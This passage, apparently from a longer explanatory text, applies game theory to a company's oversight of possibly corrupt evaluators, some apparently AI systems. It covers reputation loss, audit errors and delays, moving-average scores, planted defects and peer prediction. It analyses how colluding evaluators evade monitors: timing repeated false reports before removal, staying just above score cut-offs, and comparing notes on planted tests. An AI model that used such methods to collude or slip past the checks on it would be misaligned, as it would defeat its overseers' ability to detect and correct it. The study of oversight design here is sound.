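These figures assume that A's later partners treat it the same whether or not it betrayed B. If they all refuse to collude with a known betrayer, A loses the full surplus every week, and the required reward returns to 76.

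*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the folk theorem to people who keep changing partners. In one of its arrangements, each person carries a label that changes with their conduct, and partners need to see only the label. A list of known informers would serve as these labels for corrupt evaluators, and the company could create one by accident if it published the names of those who claimed rewards.

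Kandori also gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only their own experience. A member who is cheated starts cheating later partners, who do the same in turn, until cooperation breaks down everywhere. In a pool of 20, the number who have stopped cooperating can at most double each round, so full collapse takes at least four rounds after the first betrayal. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, shows that this contagion can sustain cooperation even when players cannot recognise their opponents. It does not require players to be excessively patient, and it still works with small amounts of noise.

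Contagion therefore requires the victim to notice the betrayal, but not to know who committed it or tell anyone else. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time. This would prevent lasting partnerships and make labels useless, but it would not stop contagion. The company would also have to keep a private record of who holds each pseudonym, or evaluators could shed their bad reputations by changing names.

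However, Kandori's and Ellison's contagion results concern the prisoner's dilemma, and they apply better to reviewers than to the company's evaluators. A cheated reviewer loses nothing in the current round by refusing to inflate the next partner's score, because honesty is the best choice in a single round, but a cheated evaluator who refuses the supplier's next bribe gives up 4 a week to punish someone it may never meet again. Unless the evaluator expects its next partner to refuse too, it has little reason to spread the punishment by refusing.

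Size also limits what a community can enforce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, contrast small groups, whose members can observe and exclude a betrayer, with large groups that know little about past conduct and may have to rely on contagion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, study how much information a group of N members needs to cooperate when everyone sees the same signals and each member's conduct is partly random. They measure this information by the channel capacity C, the most the signals can reveal about what members did. Cooperation is impossible if C/N is much smaller than 1−δ, so at a given δ a group ten times as large needs about ten times as much information.

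Sugaya and Wolitzky also find that punishing everyone for any betrayal, as in a price war, is almost useless in a large group, because the patience it requires grows nearly exponentially with the group's size. Large cartels tend to watch members individually instead. Their example is a legal cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors their sales and searches the premises of those who break its rules. A few evaluators who all know each other can enforce a corrupt agreement much more easily, and can more easily identify an anonymous reporter.

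### Reviewers who trade favours

Xing and Brian work out these conditions in a model with four stages. First, a reviewer posts an invitation and gets a reply from a stranger, who may be a willing partner or may be collecting evidence. One of them must then reveal which submission is theirs, and the other can reciprocate or report them. Each then privately bids to review the other's paper. Finally, a reviewer who gets the partner's paper decides whether to inflate its score.

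If the two reviewers never meet again, neither can expect an inflated review from the other in the last stage, so neither has reason to bid on the other's paper, reveal a submission, or post an invitation in the earlier stages. Xing and Brian prove that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Since people do post such invitations, Xing and Brian look to repeated play for an explanation. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and members of a recruitment group can name those who break promises.

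Let b be the value of receiving an inflated review, x the cost of writing one (effort plus expected sanction), y the cost of using a bid, and ρ the chance that a bid leads to the intended assignment. Their theorem states that grim trigger sustains the exchange if and only if

δ ≥ x/b + y/(ρb).

With b = 10, x = 2, y = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3. This value of ρ is close to the 31% that a simple collusive bid achieves in their simulation of a conference, compared with 0.3% without a bid.

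The derivation averages over whether the reviewer gets the partner's paper. But a reviewer who already has the paper saves the full 2 by being honest, not 30% of it. The partnership yields 0.3 × (10 − 2) − 0.3 = 2.1 a round, so this reviewer keeps the promise only if 2.1δ/(1−δ) is at least 2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.49. The one-shot deviation principle applies to every decision, including this one, so the theorem understates the patience colluders need.

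Randomising the assignment of papers makes collusion harder to sustain. If it lowers ρ to 0.1, Xing and Brian's threshold rises to 0.5, and the threshold at the moment of writing rises to 0.8. Randomisation also makes it harder for the partners to monitor each other, because a reviewer whose partner is not assigned their paper cannot tell whether the partner failed to bid or bid and lost. The partners could agree to end the arrangement after a certain number of missed assignments in a row, but a short limit would end some partnerships in which both had kept bidding, and a long one would let a partner stop bidding for many rounds.

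For δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, their formulas allow a limit of 9 to 11 misses if the partners want to keep the chance of such a run of bad luck below 5%. At ρ = 0.1, no limit works, because keeping that chance below 5% requires a limit of at least 29, but a limit above 6 no longer deters a partner from withholding bids. Even the range of 9 to 11 is optimistic, because the formulas overstate the value of a partnership by leaving out the chance that bad luck ends it.

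The model also implies that someone who has just received a stranger's submission details will report them only if the reward exceeds the value of the partnership, which is 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21 in the example. Lowering ρ to 0.1 reduces this value to 5. Organisers can also deter collusion by sending false replies to invitations, because the first person to reveal a submission needs to be confident that the reply is genuine. If that person would lose 21 by being reported and the partnership is also worth 21, the reply must be at least 50% likely to be genuine.

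Collusion is easier to sustain when inflated reviews take less effort to write. In a simulated population of 20,000 reviewers, 68% could sustain collusion when writing a convincing inflated review by hand took effort equal to 40% of the benefit. The share rose to 92% when help from a language model cut that effort to 8%. These figures show how sensitive the result is to effort, but they do not estimate how common collusion is, because the simulated reviewers behave as the simulation's model assumes and conferences do not release the bidding data needed to test it.

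### Training evaluators not to retaliate

When the overseer trains the evaluators, it can try to train them not to retaliate. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* does this for programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. The method measures the distance between how a program acts after a rival betrays it and how it acts after the rival stays loyal. If a program colludes 90% of the time after loyalty and 20% of the time after betrayal, the distance is 0.7. During training, the method multiplies this distance by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the program's reward.

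The paper proves that any non-trivial penal code between two players produces a distance of at least some positive number ε*. If a detector labels betrayals wrongly with probability at most α, and α is less than half of ε*, a penalty strength above

(highest payoff − lowest payoff)/(ε* − 2α)

ensures that no penal code on which training settles involves retaliation. With payoffs between 0 and 15, ε* = 0.5 and α = 0.1, λ must exceed 50. The proof covers two players with finitely many actions, who react to a limited record of recent play. It treats learned collusion as a penal code, an assumption that the paper bases on earlier experiments, and it does not show that training settles at all.

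Two programs could also stop retaliating and each charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. The method therefore adds artificial experiences in which a program undercuts its rival and suffers no retaliation. This part is unproven, but the experiments suggest it is necessary. On a scale where 0 is competitive pricing and 1 is full collusion, two untreated programs averaged 0.88, and the combined method with λ = 0.2 brought them to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the artificial experiences alone hardly reduced it. With three programs, λ = 0.2 was only partly effective, but 0.5 brought collusion close to zero.

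If the same training worked on the company's evaluators, B would keep colluding with A after a betrayal, so A would lose no future surplus by reporting B. The company could then get A to report with a reward just above the current week's surplus of 4, instead of 76 or 80. It would still have to offer a reward, because the supplier pays both evaluators whether or not they can threaten each other.

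## How errors, delay and forgetting change the reputation loss

The threat of dismissal amounts to a loss of 95 for evaluator A only if the company never dismisses an honest evaluator by mistake, acts the week after a detection, and never gives an old offence less weight. In practice, audits produce errors, investigations take months, and many scoring systems give results less weight as they age.

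### False alarms

Suppose that the company wrongly concludes, with probability e each week, that an honest evaluator has colluded, and dismisses it for good. The detection probability p = 0.2 is now the total chance of dismissal after a week of collusion. An honest evaluator earns r this week and keeps its position with probability 1−e, so the position is worth

H = r/(1−δ(1−e)).

Colluding for one week raises the chance of dismissal from e to p. The expected loss from colluding is therefore δ(p−e)H. False alarms reduce this loss because they make the position worth less and because even an honest evaluator may be dismissed.

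| False-alarm rate e | Value of honesty at δ = 0.95 | Expected loss at δ = 0.95 | Expected loss as δ approaches 1 | Lowest δ that deters a bribe of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 19 | No limit | 0.909 |
| 0.02 | 72.5 | 12.4 | 45 | 0.935 |
| 0.05 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 15 | 0.976 |
| 0.10 | 34.5 | 3.3 | 5 | None |

A long enough relationship can deter any bribe if there are no errors, but with errors the expected loss approaches (p−e)r/e as δ approaches 1 and never exceeds it. An honest evaluator expects to last only 1/e weeks before a mistaken dismissal, however long the company survives, so it never has more than r/e to lose. In the example, once e reaches 1/15, or about 6.7%, no discount factor is high enough to deter a bribe of 10.

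The limit can also be written as (p/e − 1)r, so it depends on the ratio of correct to mistaken dismissals and not on how often the company audits. Suppose the company doubles the number of audits without improving them, which raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 and e from 0.05 to 0.1. The expected loss rises from 7.3 to 9.8, still too little to deter collusion, and the position becomes worth a third less to an honest evaluator. Keeping the original number of audits and checking each flag a second time works better. If the second check clears 90% of the honest evaluators and mistakenly clears 10% of the corrupt ones, p falls to 0.18 but e falls to 0.005, and the expected loss rises to 15.2.

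### Punishment after an ambiguous signal

Economists call this situation *imperfect public monitoring*. Everyone sees the same signal, such as an audit result, which depends on conduct but does not reveal it. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a cartel with this problem. Each firm chooses its output in secret and sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak.

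The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. When it falls below the trigger, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that weak demand set off every price war. They still compete, because if they did not respond to low prices, each firm would gain by producing more.

The company faces the same awkward duty. If its threat works and all its evaluators are honest, everyone it dismisses is innocent, yet it has to keep dismissing them. A temporary exclusion makes these mistakes cheaper. If an exclusion lasts T weeks, an honest evaluator's position is worth

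H = r/(1−δ+δe(1−δ^T)),

and the expected loss from colluding is δ(p−e)(1−δ^T)H.

With e = 0.02 and δ = 0.95, an exclusion must last at least 28 weeks to deter a bribe of 10, compared with 15 weeks when audits never err. Under the 28-week exclusion, an honest evaluator's position is worth 77.5, only 5 more than under permanent dismissal. The difference is much larger in a longer relationship. At δ = 0.99, an exclusion of 16 weeks is enough, and the position is worth 386 instead of 168. Permanent dismissal would deter bribes of almost 30 at that δ, but a company that faces only bribes of 10 can deter them with the 16-week exclusion and avoid eliminating most of its evaluators' expected income.

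Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, argues that a finite, publicly visible punishment can produce the same thresholds for inspection and deception as ending the relationship. Inspections never err in that part of the model, so the argument for a finite punishment does not depend on protecting innocent players from being punished by mistake.

People may not forgive after a set period. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in the laboratory and found that monitoring was a key factor in helping subjects collude. But their behaviour fit permanent price wars better than the temporary ones the theory is known for.

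### Delayed removal

Now suppose that audits never accuse an honest evaluator, but the company takes time to build a case. If it catches A colluding, it removes A ten weeks after the act, and A keeps earning its rent until then. The rents from week ten onwards are worth 59.9 today, so the expected loss from a single act of collusion is 0.2 × 59.9, or about 12.0. This exceeds the bribe of 10, so a company that considers only a single act would conclude that A will be honest.

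But A can collude in all ten weeks before the first possible removal. The ten bribes are worth about 80 today, and the expected loss of rent is only about 47. If each act carried its own expected loss of 12.0, the total would be about 96. The actual loss is about half that because the company can dismiss A only once.

The deterrent fails at the second false report. A week after the first, there is already a 20% chance that A will be dismissed whatever A does next. A second false report matters only in the other 80% of cases, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 12.0 = 9.6, which is less than the bribe. The expected loss from a third is 7.7. Planning to collude for only three weeks therefore leaves A slightly better off than staying honest.

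Applying the one-shot deviation principle reveals this, because the histories it covers include the one in which A colluded last week and the company has not yet acted. A gains by colluding again there. Testing only the honest path misses this, as it missed the case of the provider whose deposit had already shrunk.

The table compares the two calculations for different delays. Honesty is worth 100 in every row.

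| Weeks from act to removal | Expected loss from one act | Value of colluding every week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.0 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 106.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 150.3 |
| 13 | 10.3 | 171.7 |
| 14 | 9.8 | 178.1 |

A delay of four weeks is therefore the longest that the company can afford. The single-act test would have allowed 13.

The company could hold back A's rent, with interest, until the audits for that week are complete, and keep everything A earned from the first detected act onwards. The expected loss from a single act then rises to 20. Even so, colluding every week is worth about 117 with a ten-week delay, because the supplier keeps paying bribes while the audits are pending. A separate fine for each detected act avoids this problem. If the company collects it ten weeks after the act, a fine above 83.5 makes each further false report unprofitable, however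 many earlier ones are still under investigation. A deposit would have to be 835 to cover ten outstanding acts, because the company could take a single deposit of 83.5 only once.

A longer relationship also helps when there is a delay, and the expected loss does not face the limit that false alarms impose. At δ = 0.99 and a ten-week delay, honesty is worth 500 and constant collusion about 196.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) finds that when monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but reporting accumulated information sooner reduces them if the interest rate is small.

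Suppose that in the company example p is 0.2 and e is 0.05, and that the company opens its audit results only every second week and dismisses A only if both weeks produced a flag. An honest evaluator then has a 0.25% chance of dismissal every two weeks, and one that colludes in one of the two weeks has a 1% chance. As δ approaches 1, the expected loss from colluding once approaches 30, twice the limit when the company decides weekly.

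The rule depends on withholding the first week's result from A until the second week is over. If A knew that the first week was clean, it could collude in the second without risk. The rule also requires A to be very patient. At δ = 0.95 the expected loss under the rule is below 1, and it exceeds the loss under weekly decisions only when the arrangement is expected to last many hundreds of weeks.

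### Moving-average scores

Many rating systems neither dismiss nor exclude anyone. They keep a score that moves part of the way towards each new result, and a later section describes some that do this for AI evaluators. Suppose that A's result for the week is 0 if the company detects a false report and 1 otherwise. The company then sets

new score = (1−γ) × old score + γ × result,

where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It pays A an extra m for each unit of score, so a perfect score earns m and a score of zero earns nothing.

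A detected false report lowers next week's score by γ. The week after, a fraction 1−γ of that reduction remains, then (1−γ)², and so on. In present value, A loses

mγδ[1 + δ(1−γ) + δ²(1−γ)² + …] = mγδ/(1−δ(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.1, m = 5 and δ = 0.95, this is 0.475/0.145, or about 3.3, whereas A would lose 95 under permanent dismissal. Multiplying 3.3 by the detection probability of 0.2 gives an expected loss from colluding of less than 0.7, compared with a bribe of 10.

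As δ approaches 1, the loss from one detected offence approaches m, one week's full premium, but never exceeds it, because the reductions in the score add up to exactly 1 over all future weeks. Greater patience alone therefore cannot deter a bribe larger than m. Changing γ affects only how quickly A loses the money. At γ = 1, the company judges A on last week alone, and the loss is 4.75. To deter a bribe of 10 with γ = 0.1, the company would need an m above 76, which would make the pay gap between the best and worst scores more than 15 times the original rent.

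The single-week test is at least reliable under such a score. Each detection reduces future pay by the same amount, whatever happened before, so ten offences cost ten times as much as one, apart from discounting. If A colludes every week, its score settles at around 0.8, and each week it loses about 1 in pay and collects 10 in bribes.

The company could try to make the penalty harsher with a cut-off, paying the full rent to anyone with a score of at least 0.8 and dismissing anyone below it. But A can avoid dismissal because it knows the rule and its own score. With γ = 0.1, one detection multiplies the score by 0.9, so A can collude whenever its score is at least 0.89 without risking a fall below 0.8. Starting from a perfect score, two detections in a row take A to 0.81. It then reports honestly for six weeks, until its score is back above 0.89, and starts colluding again without having lost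 any rent.

*Chasing Stars* (Hunter, 2020) describes this kind of incentive on review platforms that round a firm's average rating to the nearest half star. Firms take costly short-run steps to stay just above a rounding threshold. A firm's incentive to improve its rating weakens as the rating rises further above the threshold.

### Why reputations fade when the signals are noisy

Clients who judge an evaluator by its whole record don't forget old results, but once that record is long, a new result barely changes their opinion.

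In the earlier example, audits flag honest evaluators in 2% of weeks and corrupt ones in 20%. A client who starts at 50% and sees 34 weeks without a flag becomes about 99.9% sure that the evaluator is honest. One flag lowers this to 99.0%. If the client pays a premium of 5 multiplied by that belief, the flag costs the evaluator 0.045 in the first week, and 12 clean weeks restore the client's belief to its earlier level. Constant collusion would take about 23 weeks, on average, to bring the client from 99.9% back to 50%.

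Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under noisy monitoring a player cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. Their working paper, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), explains why with an argument by contradiction. Suppose that clients' beliefs alone determine future pay, and that in some week clients are certain an ordinary evaluator would be as honest as an incorruptible one. They can then learn nothing from that week's audit result about which kind they face, so they ignore it. The ordinary evaluator therefore has no reason to be honest that week, which contradicts the clients' certainty.

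An ordinary evaluator must therefore collude with some probability every week. Its results then differ on average from those of an incorruptible one, and after enough weeks clients learn which type it is. The full proof does not need the assumption that pay depends only on beliefs. A follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), extends the result to cases where the player cannot observe its own reputation.

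The argument fails with perfect monitoring because one false report would expose an ordinary evaluator and end its premium. The evaluator could therefore have reason to stay honest forever, and clients would never find out which kind it was.

The working paper's example uses the same payoffs as the first section, where the firm earns 2 a round by working hard for trusting customers. Suppose hard work produces a good result 98% of the time and shirking 80% of the time. If customers know the firm's motives, the most a patient firm can average in equilibrium is about 1.89. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that if customers instead think there is a small chance that the firm always works hard, a sufficiently patient firm must average close to 2 in every equilibrium, measured from the start of the game.

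The two results are compatible because they concern different periods. A patient firm's average payoff depends mostly on the early years, when clients are still unsure. The reputation fades later, which affects whoever is the client then. A company that inherits an evaluator with a long, spotless record should not assume that the incentives that produced it are still there.

Reputations can last if consumers never become certain of a firm's type. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), describe a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm can change type at any time, as if it had a new owner. Consumers always allow for the chance that a good firm has turned bad, so a poor result always hurts the firm's reputation. If the firm's cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent type always works hard. There is no such equilibrium if the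 type changes every period, because past results then give no information about the firm's current type.

Wolitzky also sets out Bengt Holmström's model of careers, in which a worker works hard to convince employers of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Suppose ability varies across workers as much as luck varies from period to period. At the start of a career, one period's output then has a weight of one half in the employers' next estimate. After 99 periods the weight is one hundredth, and effort declines with it. If ability drifts over time, the weight stops falling and some effort remains, because the employers' estimate behaves like a moving average with a constant γ. Some forgetting therefore preserves an experienced evaluator's incentives, even though a fixed moving average limits the reputation loss from one offence.

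The effect of reputation also depends on the kind of evidence available. In a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn that Wolitzky summarises, consumers learn about a firm's quality from rare events. If the only events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, firms with excellent reputations stop investing in quality because another breakthrough would add little. If the only events are breakdowns that prove low quality, those firms keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms with poor reputations may stop. An audit that proves collusion beyond doubt works like a breakdown, so it best protects the company against collusion by the evaluators it trusts most.

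A fixed penalty for each detection also avoids the fading, provided that the company still applies it to evaluators with long clean records and doesn't audit trusted evaluators less. Giving a single noisy flag little weight against a long clean record may be the correct inference, but it removes the penalty. In Lukyanov's model, inspections taper off as evidence of honesty accumulates. If the company halved p to 0.1 for its most trusted evaluators, their expected loss would be 9.5, and they would take the bribe.

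### When concern for reputation distorts honest reports

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which an expert's concern for reputation destroys all the value of the relationship, even though the expert would be honest without that concern. In the cases discussed so far, a stronger concern for reputation has always favoured honesty.

Their expert is a car mechanic, an example restated in *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008). Each period a new motorist decides whether to hire the mechanic. The car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. A good mechanic has the same interests as the motorist. A bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made,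 but not what the cars needed.

If everyone knows that the mechanic is good, there is an equilibrium in which the mechanic always makes the right repair and every motorist hires. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad, and take u = 1 and w = 2. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so a motorist who hires one loses 0.5 on average. Even if a good mechanic would always make the right repair, motorists therefore hire only if the chance that the mechanic is bad is at most two-thirds.

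An honest mechanic replaces an engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The chance that the mechanic is bad is about 56% after seven replacements in a row and about 72% after eight, at which point motorists leave and never return.

Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic u = 1 but ends the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair and loses the mechanic w = 2, but it proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one would never do it. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, the tune-up is worthwhile whenever the discount factor δ exceeds (u+w)/(2u+w), which is 3/4 here.

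The eighth motorist can work this out. A good mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needed, which is no better for the motorist than always replacing the engine, so the eighth motorist does not hire. Seven new engines in a row are then enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the mechanic's wish to avoid eight engines in a row stops even the first motorist from hiring, although an honest mechanic had only a 1 in 256 chance of starting that way.

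The step-by-step version relies on motorists always hiring a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, motorists occasionally hire in some equilibria, but Ely and Välimäki show that the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1. More patience makes the problem worse because the mechanic cares more about future business.

Ely and colleagues find that the effect occurs only when clients can decline to take part, honest conduct sometimes looks like misconduct, and the expert can look better by doing worse work. Telling later motorists how the repairs turned out helps only if the information is perfectly accurate. A small chance that the mechanic is incorruptible does not help, but a large one does. With the payoffs used here, motorists always hire if at least a third of mechanics always make the right repair.

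The company would create the same problem if some batches were good and it judged evaluators by how often they passed batches. Because a corrupt evaluator passes everything, an honest one that received seven good batches in a row would be tempted to reject the eighth to show that the supplier had not bought it. The company has an advantage over a passing motorist because it will use the evaluator again and so gains from its later honesty. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. The company could commit to keeping an evaluator through a long run of passes and dismissing it only when an audit of a batch shows that the evaluator's report was false.

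Concern for reputation can also make reports less honest when an evaluator's customers are the people it evaluates. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines private garages in California that test vehicle emissions on the state's behalf. Motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Demand also responded to a garage's failure rate across all its customers, so a garage with a reputation for strictness would lose business. In the terms used here, r was negative for honest reports, so more patience would have made the garages more lenient unless the state imposed a larger loss of its own.

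## Who detects collusion when every checker may be corrupt

Every deterrence condition so far requires some chance that a false report is discovered, either the detection probability p or the independent audit probability a. The company can try to create that chance by waiting for bad batches to fail in use, paying a trusted party to audit, comparing its evaluators' reports with one another, or hiring more evaluators to check the first ones.

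A company can detect collusion without an honest checker by waiting for the software to break, because customers will notice, but the failure may come too late to deter the evaluators. Suppose every bad batch fails a year after delivery, and the company then dismisses the evaluators who passed it. The rents A would lose from week 52 onwards are worth only about 7 today, so A takes a bribe of 10 even though it knows the company will catch it. For other kinds of report, no failure ever exposes a false one. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the solution of a crime and the history of an event as examples of facts that most citizens can learn only from people with special access to the evidence.

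A trusted auditor can look for collusion before a failure occurs, but even an auditor who would never take a bribe needs a reason to do the work.

### The verifier's dilemma

In the running example, every batch is bad. Suppose instead that the threat of dismissal has led the supplier to give up bribery and deliver only good batches. Inspecting a batch takes an evaluator 1 unit of effort, and every inspection ends in a pass. An evaluator that signs without inspecting files the same report and draws the same pay without the effort. Once the evaluators stop inspecting, the supplier can deliver bad batches again.

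*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version of this for blockchains, shared records whose users verify one another's work. It assumes that a verifier can report only success or failure, that honest work always passes an honest check, and that checking costs something. Under these assumptions, no system of payments has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) where the worker and the verifiers are all honest.

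The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were such an equilibrium, and consider one verifier while everyone else is honest. Its check would always return success, so it could report success without checking. Every report, and therefore every payment, would stay the same, but the verifier would save the cost of the check. It would gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

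Paying evaluators for each bad batch they find does not solve the problem. With a reward of 50, inspecting is worth the effort only if at least 2% of batches are bad. The supplier and the evaluator can then settle into an equilibrium in which both randomise. If the supplier gains 20 when a bad batch is accepted and loses 80 when an evaluator catches one, it is indifferent between sending good and bad batches when the evaluator inspects 20% of them. The evaluator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 2% are bad. The company then accepts a bad batch in 1.6% of weeks. Doubling the reward halves this figure, but no finite reward brings it to zero. Zhao and colleagues report that opML, a system for verifying the output of AI models on a blockchain, reaches an equilibrium of this kind.

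The same problem affects the people who audit the evaluators. If the threat of detection keeps every evaluator honest, audits find no false reports, and an auditor has no reason to keep looking. The company therefore cannot simply assume that p = 0.2, and has to give someone a reason to look even when there is normally nothing to find.

### Planted violations

The theorem assumes that a check of honest work always gives the same result. The company can break that assumption by secretly adding defects to some batches.

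*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) develops this idea into a contract for monitors whose observations take effort and are private. The working paper (Rahman 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob will report one every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

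In Rahman's formal example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and watching costs Robinson 1. The owner secretly tells Friday to shirk in, say, 5% of rounds. Robinson receives about 1.05 for correctly reporting work and 20 for correctly reporting shirking. If he watches, he earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the cost of watching, the same as he would get by not watching and always giving the same report. Raising both payments slightly makes watching the better choice. The owner can get as close as he likes to constant honest work by planting shirking less often, but the payment for finding it must then rise, reaching 100 when he plants it in only 1% of rounds.

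Rahman notes that future income can replace these payments. If the company dismisses an evaluator for missing a planted defect, the reputation loss is 95 (taking the rent of 5 as net of the cost of effort). Planting defects in just over 1% of batches is then enough to make a weekly effort of 1 worthwhile.

This makes evaluators look for defects, but it does not stop them from taking bribes. The supplier knows its own defects and can describe them to A, who can then pass those and report any others. To test for collusion, the company has to plant the bribe. Rahman cites police departments that set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer paid protection. Suppose some of the offers A receives are fakes from the company, A cannot tell which, and accepting a fake means dismissal. Even with no other means of detection, A does better to refuse a bribe of 10 if more than 10/105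 of the offers, or about 9.5%, are fake. If real offers become rarer, the share of fakes rises, so the test does not weaken as it succeeds.

Rahman lists many organisations that use such tests. American airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, retailers hire mystery shoppers, and users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, slip in images whose quality they already know.

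All these tests depend on secrecy. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner told him to do, neither has to make any effort. Rahman replies that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but that offers little reassurance to an overseer who worries that evaluators might agree to share information. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) also points out that workers who receive the same planted tasks can compare their lists, identify the tasks they have in common, and make an effort only on those.

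The person who plants the violations could also sell the secret. Strulovici considers Rahman's method suitable when violations are easy to fake, the principal can commit to the scheme, and the principal cannot collude with the agents. The company meets these conditions if it runs the tests itself, but perhaps not if it leaves them to a manager the supplier can also bribe.

### Scoring evaluators against the majority

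An overseer without a trusted tester may treat the majority's report as the truth. Suppose the company hires five evaluators, accepts a batch if at least three pass it, and dismisses everyone who voted with the minority. The batch is bad, and if the company accepts it, the supplier pays 10 to each evaluator who passed it. The table gives A's payoff compared with keeping its position and taking no bribe.

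| Other evaluators who collude, out of four | A colludes | A reports honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | −95 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 | −95 |

Once most of the other evaluators collude, the penalty falls on the honest ones, as in the voting committees discussed earlier. A is then 105 better off colluding than staying honest. A longer relationship or a higher rent then strengthens the collusion, because an honest evaluator has more to lose.

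The supplier doesn't need to start with a corrupt majority. It can promise 106 to any evaluator who passes the batch and is outvoted, and still pay 10 if the company accepts the batch. If A believes the promise, colluding earns it 11 in the first row and 10 in the other two, so collusion strictly dominates honesty. All five evaluators then pass the batch, and the supplier pays 50 in total and never pays anyone 106.

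Zhao and colleagues criticise blockchain designs that assume the majority is right. They observe that Bitcoin, too, rewards people for additions to its record only when others accept them. They attribute its success partly to how easy those additions are to check, which leaves people little reason to follow others blindly.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, introduced in the essay-grading example, can improve on majority scoring by accounting for how likely each report is. An evaluator who has seen something unusual has a reason to expect that others saw it too, which an evaluator who has not looked lacks, and the payments use this difference in expectations.

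Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted "flags", harmless markers for verifiers to find. In their worked example, a quarter of the items carry flag 1 and another quarter carry flag 2. A verifier that does its job notices a flag half the time and never sees one that isn't there. Suppose verifier A is paired with an honest verifier. The honest verifier reports flag 1 on one item in eight overall, but on half of the items where A has seen flag 1. The table shows A's score for each pair of reports, where "cheat" means that the work itself is dishonest. Flag 2 works the same way.

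| A's report | Other reports nothing | Other reports flag 1 | Other reports flag 2 | Other reports a cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| A cheat | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

If A has found flag 1 and reports it, it expects ½ × 6.47 − ½ × 1.54, or about 2.47. Subtracting 2 for the effort of finding the flag leaves a net gain of 0.47. If A reports nothing instead, it expects a net loss of 4.53. If it never looks and always reports nothing, it expects ¾ × 2.10 − ¼ × 7.16, a loss of about 0.22. Only honest checking brings a positive return, even when nobody cheats and nobody knows which items carry flags.

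This result assumes that the verifiers' observations are independent given the item's true state, that the designer knows how common the flags are and how often verifiers notice them, and that the other verifiers are honest. The last assumption is the weak point for an overseer worried about collusion. If both verifiers always report nothing, each gets 2.10 per item without any effort. If both always report a cheat, each gets 7.40. An honest verifier gets about 0.28 on average after subtracting effort. Both forms of collusion are equilibria of the scoring game, as is honesty.

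In a larger group, Zhao and colleagues compare each verifier with all the others and average the scores. They prove that the incentive to be honest remains if colluding and malicious verifiers make up at most a fraction m/(2N) of the others, where N is the largest score or penalty and m is the smallest amount by which honesty gains and dishonesty loses. In the example, m is 0.2 and N is 7.4, so at most one in 74 of the others can be rogue. Larger payments can raise this fraction up to a limit. The proof assumes that colluders don't share their observations. If they do, they have a reason to submit identical reports even when their observations differ, a case Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

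### Chains of monitors

The company could hire a second evaluator to investigate the first, a third to investigate the second, and so on. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies such a chain when each evaluator can bribe the one investigating it to stay silent.

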